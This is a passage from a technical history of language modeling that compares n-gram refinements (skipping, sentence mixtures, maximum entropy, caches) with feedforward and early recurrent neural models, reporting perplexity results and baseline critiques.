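A 5-gram model that has seen "show Stan a good time" but never "show John a good time" gets no help from the longer phrase. It falls back on "a good", after which many words could follow. A skipping model adds estimates that leave out one of the context words:

P(time | show John a good) = λ × P(time | show John a good) + μ × P(time | show … a good) + (1 − λ − μ) × P(time | show John … good)

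The probabilities on the right come from separate sets of counts. Skipping also lets a trigram-sized model use words from further back by averaging estimates from different pairs of recent words.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had tested how far back useful context extends, using the million-word Brown Corpus and models that each predicted a word from a single earlier one. Perplexity on the training text was 83 when the earlier word came immediately before, 119 when it was two words back, 135 at four and 139 at five. It then stayed level up to ten words back, just below the 141 of a control that used a word 1,000 places earlier. Nearly all the information that depends on a single word's position therefore comes from the last five words.

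Goodman found the gains from skipping in 5-gram models discouraging. The gains peaked at around 10 million training words, presumably because a larger corpus contains more of the full phrases. Skipping helped trigram models more, and their gains kept growing as the corpus grew.

### Sentence mixtures

Business newspapers contain several kinds of sentence. Market reports are full of numbers and company names, for example, while personnel stories are full of promotions and resignations. Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf trained a separate n-gram model for each kind and added up the results:

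P(sentence) = the sum over types j of σⱼ × P(w₁ | type j) × P(w₂ | w₁, type j) × …

The weight σⱼ is the share of sentences expected to be of type j. The test sentence doesn't need a label, because the formula updates the weights with each word. If two types start out equally likely and the opening words are eight times as probable under the market model as under the other, the market model has 8/9 of the weight in predicting the next word. The opening words can therefore influence predictions to the end of the sentence, far beyond the two words of context a trigram uses.

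Splitting the corpus leaves each type with less training text, so the method needs a lot of data. In Goodman's tests it reduced entropy by about 0.1 bits with 100,000 words of training text and by nearly 0.3 with 284 million. Earlier researchers had typically used four to eight types, and he almost doubled the gain by using 64. He distrusted his results for 128 types, where he had to set 773 parameters from 20,000 words of held-out text.

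These gains may be underestimates. Iyer and Ostendorf had reported that using five sentence types cut perplexity by 19%, while Goodman got a cut of about 9% with four types on similar data. The difference might come from his simpler method of sorting sentences or from the unexplained gap between their baselines.

### Triggers and maximum entropy

A cache raises the probability of a word only after that word has occurred. Rosenfeld generalised this to trigger pairs, in which one word anywhere earlier in the document changes the probability of another, as "loan" does for "bank". A 20,000-word vocabulary has 400 million ordered pairs. He kept the 1.4 million that appeared together in at least nine documents and carried at least 0.001 bits of information. He then used only the best few for each word. For 68% of words, the best trigger was the word itself.

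When he averaged a trigger model with a trigram, perplexity fell by only 10%. Averaging treats the two models as rivals, and the result can never exceed the higher of their two estimates, even when independent clues point to the same word. Maximum entropy instead builds one model from all the clues. Each clue becomes a constraint. Over all the places in the training text where the last word is "the", the model's average probability for "bank" must equal the rate at which "bank" really followed. The same must hold over all the places where "loan" has occurred earlier in the document. Many models satisfy such a list of constraints, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even distribution the constraints allow. It always has this form:

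P(w | h) = exp(λ₁f₁(h, w) + λ₂f₂(h, w) + …) / Z(h)

Here h is the history, and each feature f equals 1 when its clue applies and 0 otherwise. Dividing by Z(h), the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the terms are added inside an exponential, the effects of the clues multiply. If "the" triples the score of "bank" and an earlier "loan" quadruples it, together they multiply the score by twelve before the division by Z(h).

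Training starts from arbitrary weights. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, the program runs the model over the corpus, compares each feature's expected count under the model with its actual count, and adjusts the weights. Computing Z(h) at every position makes this slow. Rosenfeld needed about 200 days of computation on a DEC Alpha workstation (4,800 processor-hours) to train on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. To finish in two or three weeks, he spread the job over many machines and dropped word pairs and triples that occurred fewer than nine times.

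| Perplexity by training size | 1 million | 5 million | 38 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 269 | 173 | 105 |
| Trigram and caches | 193 | 133 | 88 |
| Trigram, caches and maximum entropy | 163 | 108 | 71 |
| Total cut | 39% | 38% | 32% |
| Bits saved by the caches | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Further bits saved by maximum entropy | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The maximum entropy model combined ordinary n-grams with triggers and skipped-word contexts. With a million words of training text, caches that took almost no computation to build accounted for two thirds of the 39% reduction in perplexity. The maximum entropy model took much more computation, but its contribution grew with more text and exceeded that of the caches at 38 million words.

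Some of that part may be due to the baseline, which was a back-off trigram without Kneser-Ney smoothing. Goodman thought Rosenfeld's system might have beaten his own if it had used newer smoothing. But his pilot experiments with maximum entropy had negative results, and he knew of no work in which it clearly beat n-gram models given the same information. He also noted that triggers cut perplexity by about 25% on their own but by only 7% to 15% when added to a model that already had a cache.

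### One model with everything in it

Goodman left out triggers and combined the rest. He trained the combined model on each of his four sets of business news, which ranged from 100,000 to 284 million words, using the same vocabulary each time. The model used four sentence types. Within each type, it predicted the class of the next word and then the word given its class. For each step, it averaged twelve estimates from 5-grams, skipped contexts and caches. A search program tuned all the weights and discounts together on held-out text, whereas most researchers tuned one component at a time.

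When trained on 100,000 words, the combination reduced entropy by 0.91 bits compared with a Katz trigram. The reduction would have been larger, but a corpus that small lacks most of the vocabulary, and the program had put many words in poor classes. Adding an ordinary 5-gram as a safeguard increased the reduction to 1.006 bits, a 50% cut in perplexity, which gave *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* its title. With 284 million words of training data, the cut was 41%.

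He also tested each refinement by adding it alone to a simple model and by removing it from the full one. The 2001 report shows the results as charts, but Goodman, in *Putting It All Together*, had printed figures from a slightly smaller version of the experiment. Converted to bits per word, they are:

| Refinement | Added alone, 100,000 words | Loss if removed, 100,000 words | Added alone, 290 million words | Loss if removed, 290 million words |
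|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 5-grams | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Sentence mixtures | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Skipped words | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Word classes | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Kneser-Ney smoothing | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The starting point for "added alone" is a Kneser-Ney trigram, except in the last row, where it is a Katz trigram. A negative number means the refinement made the model worse. The losses from classes at the smallest corpus size are partly due to tuning, because this earlier version used 128 and 256 classes for every corpus size, whereas in 2001 Goodman chose the number separately for each size.

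Caches help most when training text is scarce and longer contexts help most when it is plentiful, so a paper that tested only one amount of training text could have reported either as the most valuable refinement, depending on the amount.

### Why the gains do not simply add

Kneser-Ney smoothing and longer contexts improve a model more in combination than their separate effects suggest. With 10 million words of training data in Goodman's earlier experiment, Kneser-Ney smoothing improved a trigram model by 0.13 bits, while moving from trigrams to 5-grams made a Katz model 0.08 bits worse. These changes add up to a gain of 0.05 bits, but making both gained 0.20 bits. The cause is again that Katz smoothing handles low counts poorly. For the same reason, Kneser-Ney smoothing improves a trigram model trained on 290 million words by only 0.05 bits, but removing it from the full model makes that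 model 0.29 bits worse.

Other refinements overlap. On his largest corpus, Goodman found that using four sentence types reduced entropy by 0.12 bits with a trigram but 0.08 with a 5-gram. With 32 types, the reductions were 0.27 bits with a trigram and 0.18 with a 5-gram, so the gain was about a third smaller with the 5-gram in both cases. Sentence types and 5-grams both capture links between distant words, and both spread the training text more thinly. Skipping lost more than half its benefit in the full model, where 5-grams and classes already covered many of the same cases. Rosenfeld had seen a similar overlap with a million words of training text. Contexts that skipped the latest word cut perplexity by 8% on their own but by only 1% to 2% when the model already had triggers.

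Methods that look different can overlap too. Structured language models, which Ciprian Chelba and Frederick Jelinek introduced in 1998, parse the sentence as they go and predict the next word from its grammar. Goodman and Chelba averaged one with a cache model, expecting little overlap, and perplexity fell by 8.8%. When they averaged it with a class model about as good as the cache model, perplexity fell by 5.3%. This suggests, very roughly, that word classes already provided 40% of what the parser contributed. Goodman and Chelba drew opposite conclusions from the result, with Chelba more impressed by the other 60%.

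Some refinements overlapped and others reinforced each other, but across the whole system these effects nearly cancelled out. On the largest corpus, the separate gains over a Kneser-Ney trigram added up to about 0.9 bits, and the full model saved about 0.8. Goodman took this as a sign that further small improvements would also carry over to the best models.

### Was the progress an illusion?

In the same report, Goodman argued that most language modeling research, including his own, gave an illusion of progress. A marginal note labels the passage a "long rambling cynical diatribe". His first complaint was about baselines. The typical paper pointed out that trigrams miss long-distance links, proposed a remedy and beat a trigram. It almost never compared the remedy with a well-smoothed 5-gram or with a trigram plus a cache, which researchers had known about for more than ten years. Some papers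 added a cache to their own method but not to the trigram they compared it with. He conceded in a footnote that calling his Katz trigram a fair baseline was misleading too.

In his earlier experiment, with 290 million words, the full model had a perplexity of 36, against 66 for the Katz trigram, a reduction of 45% or 0.86 bits. A Kneser-Ney 5-gram would have had a perplexity of about 49. The full model improves on that by 26%, or 0.44 bits, so about half of the 0.86-bit gain came from smoothing and longer contexts. Without the caches, the full model would have had a perplexity of about 41, and its gain over the 5-gram would have been only 0.25 bits.

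Goodman's second complaint was the size of the combined model. Moving from trigrams to 5-grams at least doubles the size of a model, his classes multiply it by nearly four, and mixtures with skipping multiply it by about four again. The combined model would have been very roughly 32 times as large as a trigram model. Goodman never built it in full. His program first scanned the test and held-out text to find which counts it would need, then collected only those from the training text. That was enough to measure perplexity, but it would not work in a speech recogniser, where the words are not known in advance.

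The third complaint was that the gains barely carried over to speech recognition. He had a speech recogniser list its 100 best transcriptions for each of about 600 utterances and used the language model to choose among them. Together, the refinements other than caching reduced word errors by 8.9% relative to a Katz trigram. Caches did not help because they stored the recogniser's output, including its mistakes. If the recogniser transcribed "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", the cache made "beach" more probable in later transcriptions. Perplexity does not reflect this problem because it is calculated using the correct earlier words.

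No language model could have removed more than about half of the errors in this test, though, because even a perfect choice from the lists would have left an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 10.1% for the recogniser's own first choices. The 8.9% reduction in errors is also close to what Goodman's view of entropy predicts. He imagined adding x% of the test text to the training text. A powerful enough model would then predict that x% perfectly, using no bits, so errors and entropy would both fall by x%. In the earlier version, the model without caches reduced entropy by about 10% on text without punctuation and reduced word errors by 8.3%. By this standard the refinements worked about as well as they should have, and the 38% cut in perplexity had raised expectations too high.

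Other evidence suggests that errors can fall faster than entropy. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed only the language model in a recogniser. Moving from a bigram to a trigram reduced cross-entropy by 13%, from 6.78 to 5.87 bits, and the word error rate by 31%, from 7.4% to 5.1%.

However, both of those models were plain n-grams, as were the 20 trigrams in Chen and Goodman's recogniser tests. In *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation*, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999) note that perplexity tracks word errors well for simple n-grams but, according to earlier reports, poorly for more complicated models. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) describe the link as weaker than researchers once thought. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity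 for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) gives a likely reason. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, but a recogniser uses the model to tell the correct words from wrong ones that sound similar. A refinement can therefore improve a model's predictions of correct text without making it much better at telling those words apart.

Still, a recogniser could benefit from a model that used earlier parts of a document. Rosenfeld's model, which included triggers and caches, reduced word errors by 10% to 14%. According to Goodman, it reduced them by about 10% even when it adapted to the recogniser's uncorrected output, where his own caches had failed.

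In his 2000 review, Rosenfeld offered a rule of thumb for perplexity reductions. He considered 5% usually too small to matter in practice, 10% to 20% noteworthy and of some benefit to the application in most cases, and 30% or more over a good baseline "quite significant (and rare!)". On the largest corpus in Goodman's earlier experiment, classes cut the perplexity of a Kneser-Ney trigram by 4%, skipping and sentence mixtures by 9% each, and caches by 15%. Only caches passed 10%, and they were the only refinement that Goodman's recogniser could not use. All the refinements together cut perplexity by 26% relative to a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, close to Rosenfeld's top category, but the combined model was too large to deploy.

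## Testing feedforward neural models against that baseline

Word classes let a model use data about "Wednesday" to make predictions about "Tuesday", but only crudely, because each word normally belongs to a single class. In 2000, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent) replaced the classes with a neural network that learns how similar words are while it learns to predict the next one. The network is feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through it in one direction, from a fixed number of previous words to probabilities for the next word. Its perplexity was about a quarter lower than a trigram's. The following year, Goodman reran the comparison with better n-gram models, and most of the neural network's advantage disappeared.

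### From word vectors to probabilities

The network stores a vector for each word in its vocabulary, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that usually start out random. To predict a word, it looks up the vectors of the previous n−1 words and joins them end to end into one long vector, x. A hidden layer multiplies x by a table of weights, H, adds a constant to each result and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. An output layer then combines the hidden values into a score, y, for every word in the vocabulary. The last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

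y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(w | context) = exp(y_w) / (the sum of exp(yᵢ) over every word i in the vocabulary)

U holds the output layer's weights, and b and d are the constants. Wx is an optional direct connection from the word vectors to the scores. For a three-word vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

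Rosenfeld's maximum entropy model has the same form, but he had to choose its features by hand, while the network learns both its features and their weights.

Training works by gradient descent. At each word of the corpus, the program calculates how a small change in each weight and each vector entry would affect the probability of the word that came next. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises this probability. If the network gave a word probability p, the adjustment to that word's score is proportional to 1 − p if the word occurred and to −p if it did not.

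A toy network shows how similar words come to share evidence. It uses one word of context, two numbers per vector and only the direct connection. Suppose the training text contains "Wednesday morning" but never "Tuesday morning". The training step for "Wednesday morning" adds a multiple of the vector for "Wednesday" to the output weights of "morning". If that multiple is 0.5, the score of "morning" changes as follows:

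| Context word | Vector | Change in score of "morning" | Effect on exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.52 | × 1.68 |
| Tuesday | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.48 | × 1.62 |
| San | (−0.8, 0.9) | −0.31 | × 0.73 |

"Tuesday morning" gains almost as much probability as the phrase that occurred, because the two weekdays have similar vectors. The same training step also adjusts the vector for "Wednesday", so over many steps words that precede similar words end up with similar vectors. The effect multiplies with longer contexts. In an example from Bengio and his colleagues, seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" more probable, along with every mixture of the two sentences.

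### Why the output layer dominates the cost

Take a small network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 30 numbers per vector, four words of context, 50 hidden units and no direct connection:

| Part | Parameters | Multiplications per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 300,000 | 0 (look-up only) |
| Hidden layer | 6,050 | 6,000 |
| Output layer | 510,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 816,050 | 506,000 |

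The output layer does 99% of the network's multiplications. The network must do all of them even to compute the probability of one word, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. An n-gram model only looks up a few stored numbers, since its probabilities for each context already add up to 1 after training.

A fifth context word would add only 1,500 weights to this network, whereas each extra word multiplies the number of possible n-grams by 10,000.

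### Goodman's rerun

Bengio and his colleagues ran their first tests on the Brown Corpus, with 800,000 words for training, 200,000 for choosing settings and about 181,000 for testing. They merged all words that occurred three times or fewer into one symbol, which left a vocabulary of 16,383. Their baseline, a trigram model with a form of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, had a perplexity of 348. The best network used five words of context and had a perplexity of 265 alone and 258 when averaged with the trigram.

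Nearly all the gain depended on learning the vectors together with the rest of the network. When Bengio and colleagues calculated the vectors beforehand from co-occurrence counts and held them fixed, perplexity rose from 265 to 346, almost as high as the trigram's. Removing the hidden layer but keeping the direct connection raised perplexity only to 275.

Goodman obtained the data from them and used the same vocabulary and split. He first built his own simple interpolated trigram, which scored 351 and so confirmed that they had implemented their baseline properly. Then he tried better n-gram models:

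| Model, Brown Corpus | Words of context | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram (2000 paper) | 2 | 348 |
| Kneser-Ney trigram | 2 | 316 |
| Network alone | 3 | 291 |
| Class-based 4-gram | 3 | 271 |
| Class-based 6-gram | 5 | 271 |
| Best network alone | 5 | 265 |
| Best network, averaged with the trigram | 5 | 258 |
| Goodman's combination of n-grams and classes | 4 | 254.6 |

The best network beat the published trigram by 0.43 bits per word. Changing only the smoothing to Kneser-Ney reduces that lead to 0.29 bits. A class-based 6-gram, which uses the same five words of context as the network, reduces it to 0.07 bits. Goodman's combination of skipping, classes and 5-grams did 0.02 bits better than the network, a difference he called meaningless.

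With three words of context, the network had a perplexity of 291 and the class model 271, but this comparison is unfair to the network because Goodman had averaged the class model with word n-grams, while the network was used alone. The network's best score, 258, came from averaging it with the weak trigram. To save time, the network scored only a short list of likely words, and the trigram supplied the probabilities of the rest. Goodman expected that replacing this trigram with a Kneser-Ney one would lower perplexity significantly. He concluded that the neural results "really are very good" because a fairly simple network had matched the best model he could build from the same inputs, leaving out caches, which would have used words from further back.

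The 2000 paper also reports a test on 32 million words of French-language Canadian parliamentary proceedings. The best mixture had a perplexity of 44.8, compared with 54.1 for the trigram, a gain of 0.27 bits. Goodman did not rerun this test, so there is no Kneser-Ney score for comparison.

### Larger tests in 2003

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in the journal version of *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, added Kneser-Ney and class-based baselines. They repeated the Brown Corpus test and ran a larger one on Associated Press (AP) news. The AP test used 14 million words for training, about a million each for choosing settings and for testing, and a vocabulary of 17,964.

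| Test perplexity | Brown Corpus | AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser-Ney trigram, back-off | 323 | 127 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram, back-off | 321 | 117 |
| Best class-based n-gram | 312 | no gain reported |
| Network alone | 276 | not reported |
| Network averaged with interpolated trigram | 252 | 109 |

"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" reports a 24% advantage for the network on the Brown Corpus, because the best n-gram's perplexity was 24% higher than the network's. Measured as a reduction from the n-gram's perplexity, the advantage is 19%, or 0.31 bits per word. The network also gained more from a longer context. Increasing the context from two words to four lowered the perplexity of one version from 293 to 279, but lowered the Kneser-Ney model's by only two points.

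These baselines were stronger than the one in the 2000 paper, but not the strongest available. The Kneser-Ney models used back-off, although Chen and Goodman had found interpolation better. The best class-based model had a perplexity of 312, whereas Goodman had already reached 271 with classes on a Brown Corpus split of the same size and vocabulary. The network's lead is only about 0.1 bits over his 271 and almost zero over his 254.6. These comparisons are approximate, because even the interpolated trigram's perplexity changed from 348 to 336 between the two papers.

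On AP News, the mixture beat the Kneser-Ney 5-gram by only 0.10 bits. Word classes also helped less as the corpus grew, so the larger corpus may explain the smaller gain, but limited training may have contributed too. The network had only 60 hidden units, and Bengio and colleagues stopped after five passes through the corpus with no sign of overfitting. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors, or roughly 20,000 processor-hours. Each prediction required about 10 million multiplications, 99.7% of them in the output layer.

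### A simpler network that beat Kneser-Ney alone

Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, removed the tanh step. Their log-bilinear model predicts the next word's vector by multiplying each context word's vector by a table of weights for its position and adding the results. Each candidate word's score is the dot product of its own vector with the predicted one, plus a constant for how common the word is. Similar words therefore share evidence when they are being predicted, as well as when they appear in the context. The 2003 network had separate output weights for each word to be predicted.

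Mnih and Hinton trained it on the same AP News split:

| Model, AP News | Words of context | Perplexity alone | Averaged with Kneser-Ney 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 4 | 123.2 | |
| Kneser-Ney 9-gram | 8 | 124.6 | |
| Log-bilinear | 5 | 117.0 | 97.3 |
| Log-bilinear | 10 | 107.8 | 92.1 |

The smaller log-bilinear model beat the Kneser-Ney 5-gram by 0.07 bits without being combined with an n-gram model, and the larger one beat it by 0.19. Longer contexts did not improve Kneser-Ney on this corpus, but the network improved by 0.12 bits when its context doubled from five words to ten.

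The smaller lead was fragile. In a preliminary experiment with 10 million words, the model with five words of context had a perplexity of 124.7, worse than the 116.2 of a Kneser-Ney 6-gram. Mnih and Hinton attribute part of the turnaround to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the second experiment, they reduced it further near the end of training. Early neural models had more settings that could decide a comparison than n-gram models did, though n-gram models also need tuning.

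The mixtures did far better than either kind of model alone. Averaging a network at 117.0 with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram at 123.2 gave 97.3, 0.34 bits better than the 5-gram alone. A gain this large means the two models often misjudge different words. Mnih and Hinton compared their 97.3 with the 109 from 2003 and called the older result significantly worse. However, the 2003 paper describes averaging with an interpolated trigram, so some of the difference may come from Mnih and Hinton's better n-gram model.

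### Making the output layer cheaper

The log-bilinear model still scored every word in the vocabulary, and one pass through the 14 million words took 6,420 minutes, or about four and a half days. Researchers had to avoid most of that computation for neural models to compete on large corpora.

Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain, who worked on speech recognition, used the network to predict only the most frequent words and an n-gram model to predict the rest. With a short list of 2,000 words, the output layer for AP News would need about a ninth as many multiplications. But the network then cannot improve the predictions of rare words.

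*Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model* (Morin and Bengio, 2005) kept the whole vocabulary but arranged it as a binary tree with words at the ends of the branches. To find a word's probability, the network follows the path from the root to the word, estimates the probability of each left or right turn and multiplies the estimates. If the path has three turns with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's probability is 0.36. A balanced tree for 17,964 words needs about 14 of these estimates per word instead of 17,964 scores. This method is now called hierarchical softmax.

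Mnih and Hinton's 2008 follow-up, *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, reports that Morin and Bengio's tree made the network more than 100 times faster on about a million words but gave it considerably worse perplexity. Morin and Bengio had built the tree partly by hand from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Mnih and Hinton built theirs automatically by training a log-bilinear model with a random tree, then repeatedly splitting the vocabulary in two according to the word vectors the model had learned.

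| Log-bilinear model, AP News, 5 words of context | Minutes per pass | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 6,420 | 117.0 |
| Random tree | 4 | 151.2 |
| Balanced tree from learned vectors | 4 | 131.3 |
| Unbalanced tree from learned vectors | 4 | 127.0 |
| Four trees combined, with repeated words | 32 | 112.1 |

In a poor tree, unrelated words share decisions, and the random tree did 0.37 bits per word worse than the full softmax. The combined trees, which let words appear in several places, beat the full softmax by 0.06 bits and ran 200 times faster.

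The speedup came only partly from the tree. Mnih and Hinton also simplified the weights for each context position, so that each number in a context word's vector affects only the matching number in the prediction. A balanced tree alone would have reduced the main multiplications per word by a factor of about 36, and adding the simpler weights raises that factor to more than 900.

Noise-contrastive estimation leaves the output layer alone and changes the training task. For each real word in the corpus, the program draws k random "noise" words according to their overall frequency. It then trains the network to tell the real word from the noise, using this estimate:

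P(w is real) = P(w | context) / (P(w | context) + k × share of w in the corpus)

If the network gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.01, the word makes up 0.0002 of the corpus, and k is 25, then the estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 25 × 0.0002), or about 0.67. Each training step needs scores for only 26 words. It can also skip the softmax sum, because the training task pushes the exponentials of the scores to sum to about 1.

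Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, tested noise-contrastive estimation on the Penn Treebank with a log-bilinear model that used two words of context. Ordinary training took 21 hours and reached a perplexity of 163.5. With 25 noise words, the new method reached 163.1 in 1.5 hours, making it 14 times faster with no loss of quality. Perplexity was 192.5 with one noise word and 159.1 with 100. Based on the number of calculations alone, the speed-up should have been 45 times, but the new method needed about twice as many passes through the data and its code was less optimised. An older sampling method diverged in nearly all of their runs.

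The test shows that the method trains a model faster, but the resulting model does not beat the n-gram baseline. On the standard Penn Treebank set, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram has a perplexity of 143, about 0.19 bits per word better than this small network. Mnih and Teh also used the method to train larger networks on 47 million words with a vocabulary of 80,000, for which a full softmax would have been very slow. The speed-up varies with the task. On French–English translation data, *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) reports a factor of 7, with a loss of 0.2 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

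Noise-contrastive estimation saves time only in training, while a tree of words saves time in both training and use. With noise-contrastive estimation, calculating an exact probability still requires summing over the whole vocabulary, as Mnih and Teh did to measure perplexity.

### The old design with newer training methods

Later experiments help separate the limits of the feedforward design from the limits of its training. In a 2017 paper, Chelba and colleagues trained a feedforward network on the Penn Treebank with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With four words of context, the network alone reached a perplexity of 128, against 143 for the interpolated Kneser-Ney 5-gram. It therefore beat a fair baseline by 0.16 bits per word, though on a small corpus. Extending the context to eight words lowered perplexity only to 126, and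 twelve words gave 127.

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) trained the 2003 design and a series of updated versions on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They compared these models with a transformer.

| Model, WikiText-103 | Parameters | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
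| 2003 design, larger layers | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Updated design, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Updated design, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 |
| Updated design, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 million | 25.0 |

The 16-layer version uses 2.8 fewer bits per word than the model in the first row. Larger layers account for about 0.75 bits of that reduction. The next step saves 1.3 bits with fewer parameters, but it combines many changes, including dropout, a longer context window and Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Going from one layer to 16 saves another 0.7 bits.

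These figures don't isolate the value of each improvement, because the improvements depend on one another. The 16-layer network scored 660 without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It scored 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Both scores are far worse than the original design's 216, so extra layers would have helped Bengio and his colleagues little without later training methods. Sun and Iyyer also give no n-gram score for the same text, so their experiment measures how far the network improved but not whether the 2003 version would have beaten Kneser-Ney on it.

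Unlike the 2003 design, the 16-layer network receives a weighted summary of earlier tokens in addition to the vectors of the previous 15. Without that summary, its perplexity was 41.9, or 0.75 bits worse than the transformer. When Sun and Iyyer restricted both kinds of model to fewer than 20 tokens of context, the feedforward network did better than the transformer, but only the transformer kept improving with longer contexts.

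The same weakness showed up on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. The updated network, even with its summary of earlier text, predicted 0.4% of these words correctly, against 30.6% for the transformer. On ordinary passages from the same source, the network scored 30.5% and the transformer 35.8%.

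## Measuring the gain from recurrent networks, 2010 to 2012

The feedforward networks of the 2000s could use only a fixed number of previous words. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it after every word, so its context has no fixed length. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) reported that averaging several recurrent networks, some of which kept learning during the test, cut perplexity by almost 50% compared with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram trained on the same text. A single network with fixed weights cut it by 23%.

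### How the state carries context

Mikolov and his colleagues used a simple design that Jeffrey Elman had described in 1990. At each word, the network computes a new state and then the probabilities for the next word:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

Here w(t) identifies the current word, s(t−1) is the state after the previous word, and y(t) holds the probabilities. U, W and V are tables of learned weights. The function f is the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and g is the softmax.

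Suppose one number in the state tracks whether a bracket is open. Its recurrent weight is 10. An ordinary word adds −5 to its input, an opening bracket adds 5 and a closing bracket adds −15:

| Word read | Input from the word | 10 × previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary word | −5 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| opening bracket | 5 | 0.07 | 0.994 |
| ordinary word | −5 | 9.94 | 0.993 |
| ordinary word | −5 | 9.93 | 0.993 |
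| closing bracket | −15 | 9.93 | 0.006 |

The state stays at 0.993 however many ordinary words follow the opening bracket, so the output layer can keep the closing bracket probable throughout. A feedforward network would need separate weights for each position the bracket could occupy in its window, and could not use the bracket once it fell outside the window. More generally, a recurrent network can treat alike not only similar words, as a feedforward network can, but also whole histories that lead to similar states.

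### Training through time

The 2010 networks learned by ordinary backpropagation, which treats the previous state as a fixed input. It adjusts the weights to predict the next word, but does not reward the network for storing information that will help several words later. Mikolov (2012) writes in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* that a network trained this way keeps such information "more by luck than by design".

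Backpropagation through time fixes this by laying out one copy of the network for each recent word, with the same weights in every copy. A recurrent network that has read five words then looks like a feedforward network with five hidden layers, and the program can pass the error back from each layer to the one before:

e(t−1) = (Wᵀ e(t)) × s(t−1) × (1 − s(t−1))

The vector e(t) records how a small change in each state unit's input at word t affects the prediction, and Wᵀ applies the recurrent weights in the reverse direction. The program adds up the weight changes from all the copies and applies the total in one step.

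The formula also shows why distant words are hard to learn from. For the bracket unit, each step back multiplies the error by 10 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.07, so only about two millionths of it remain after five words. The unit could hold the bracket indefinitely, but training could hardly find the weights that make it do so. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The error can also grow. With a state of 0.5, the factor is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and after ten words the error is more than 9,000 times as large. This exploding gradient overwrites the weights with meaningless values. Mikolov prevented this by limiting the error at each unit to between −15 and 15, and found that he could not train networks on large corpora without the limit.

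About five steps back were enough for word models. Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, compared the two training methods on the Penn Treebank and on 4 million words of Switchboard telephone conversations:

| Test perplexity | Penn Treebank | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141 | 92.9 |
| Feedforward network | 141 | 85.1 |
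| Recurrent, ordinary backpropagation | 137 | 81.3 |
| Recurrent, backpropagation through time | 123 | 77.5 |

On the Penn Treebank, replacing the feedforward network with a recurrent one lowered cross-entropy by only 0.04 bits per word, and training the recurrent network with backpropagation through time lowered it by another 0.16. On Switchboard, each change lowered it by about 0.07.

### The speech experiments of 2010

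The first large test used newspaper text and a *Wall Street Journal* speech recognition task. The language models chose among the recogniser's 100 best transcriptions of each utterance. Although 37 million words of training text were available, Mikolov and colleagues trained their networks on at most 6.4 million, because the most complex networks already took several weeks to train. They measured perplexity on 230,000 held-out words.

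| Training words | Perplexity, Kneser-Ney 5-gram | Perplexity, averaged with one recurrent network | Bits saved | Word errors, 5-gram | Word errors, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 0.31 | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 0.35 | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | 0.50 | 13.5% | 11.7% |

The reported cut of almost 50% is much larger than you would expect from these figures because it depends on two additions. The first is averaging several networks with different random starting weights or different sizes. The second is what Mikolov and his colleagues called dynamic models, which take a training step on each test word after predicting it. These models behave much like a cache, but related words share weights, so frequent mentions of "dog" also make "cat" more probable.

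| Models trained on 6.4 million words | Perplexity | Bits saved over the 5-gram |
|---|---|---|
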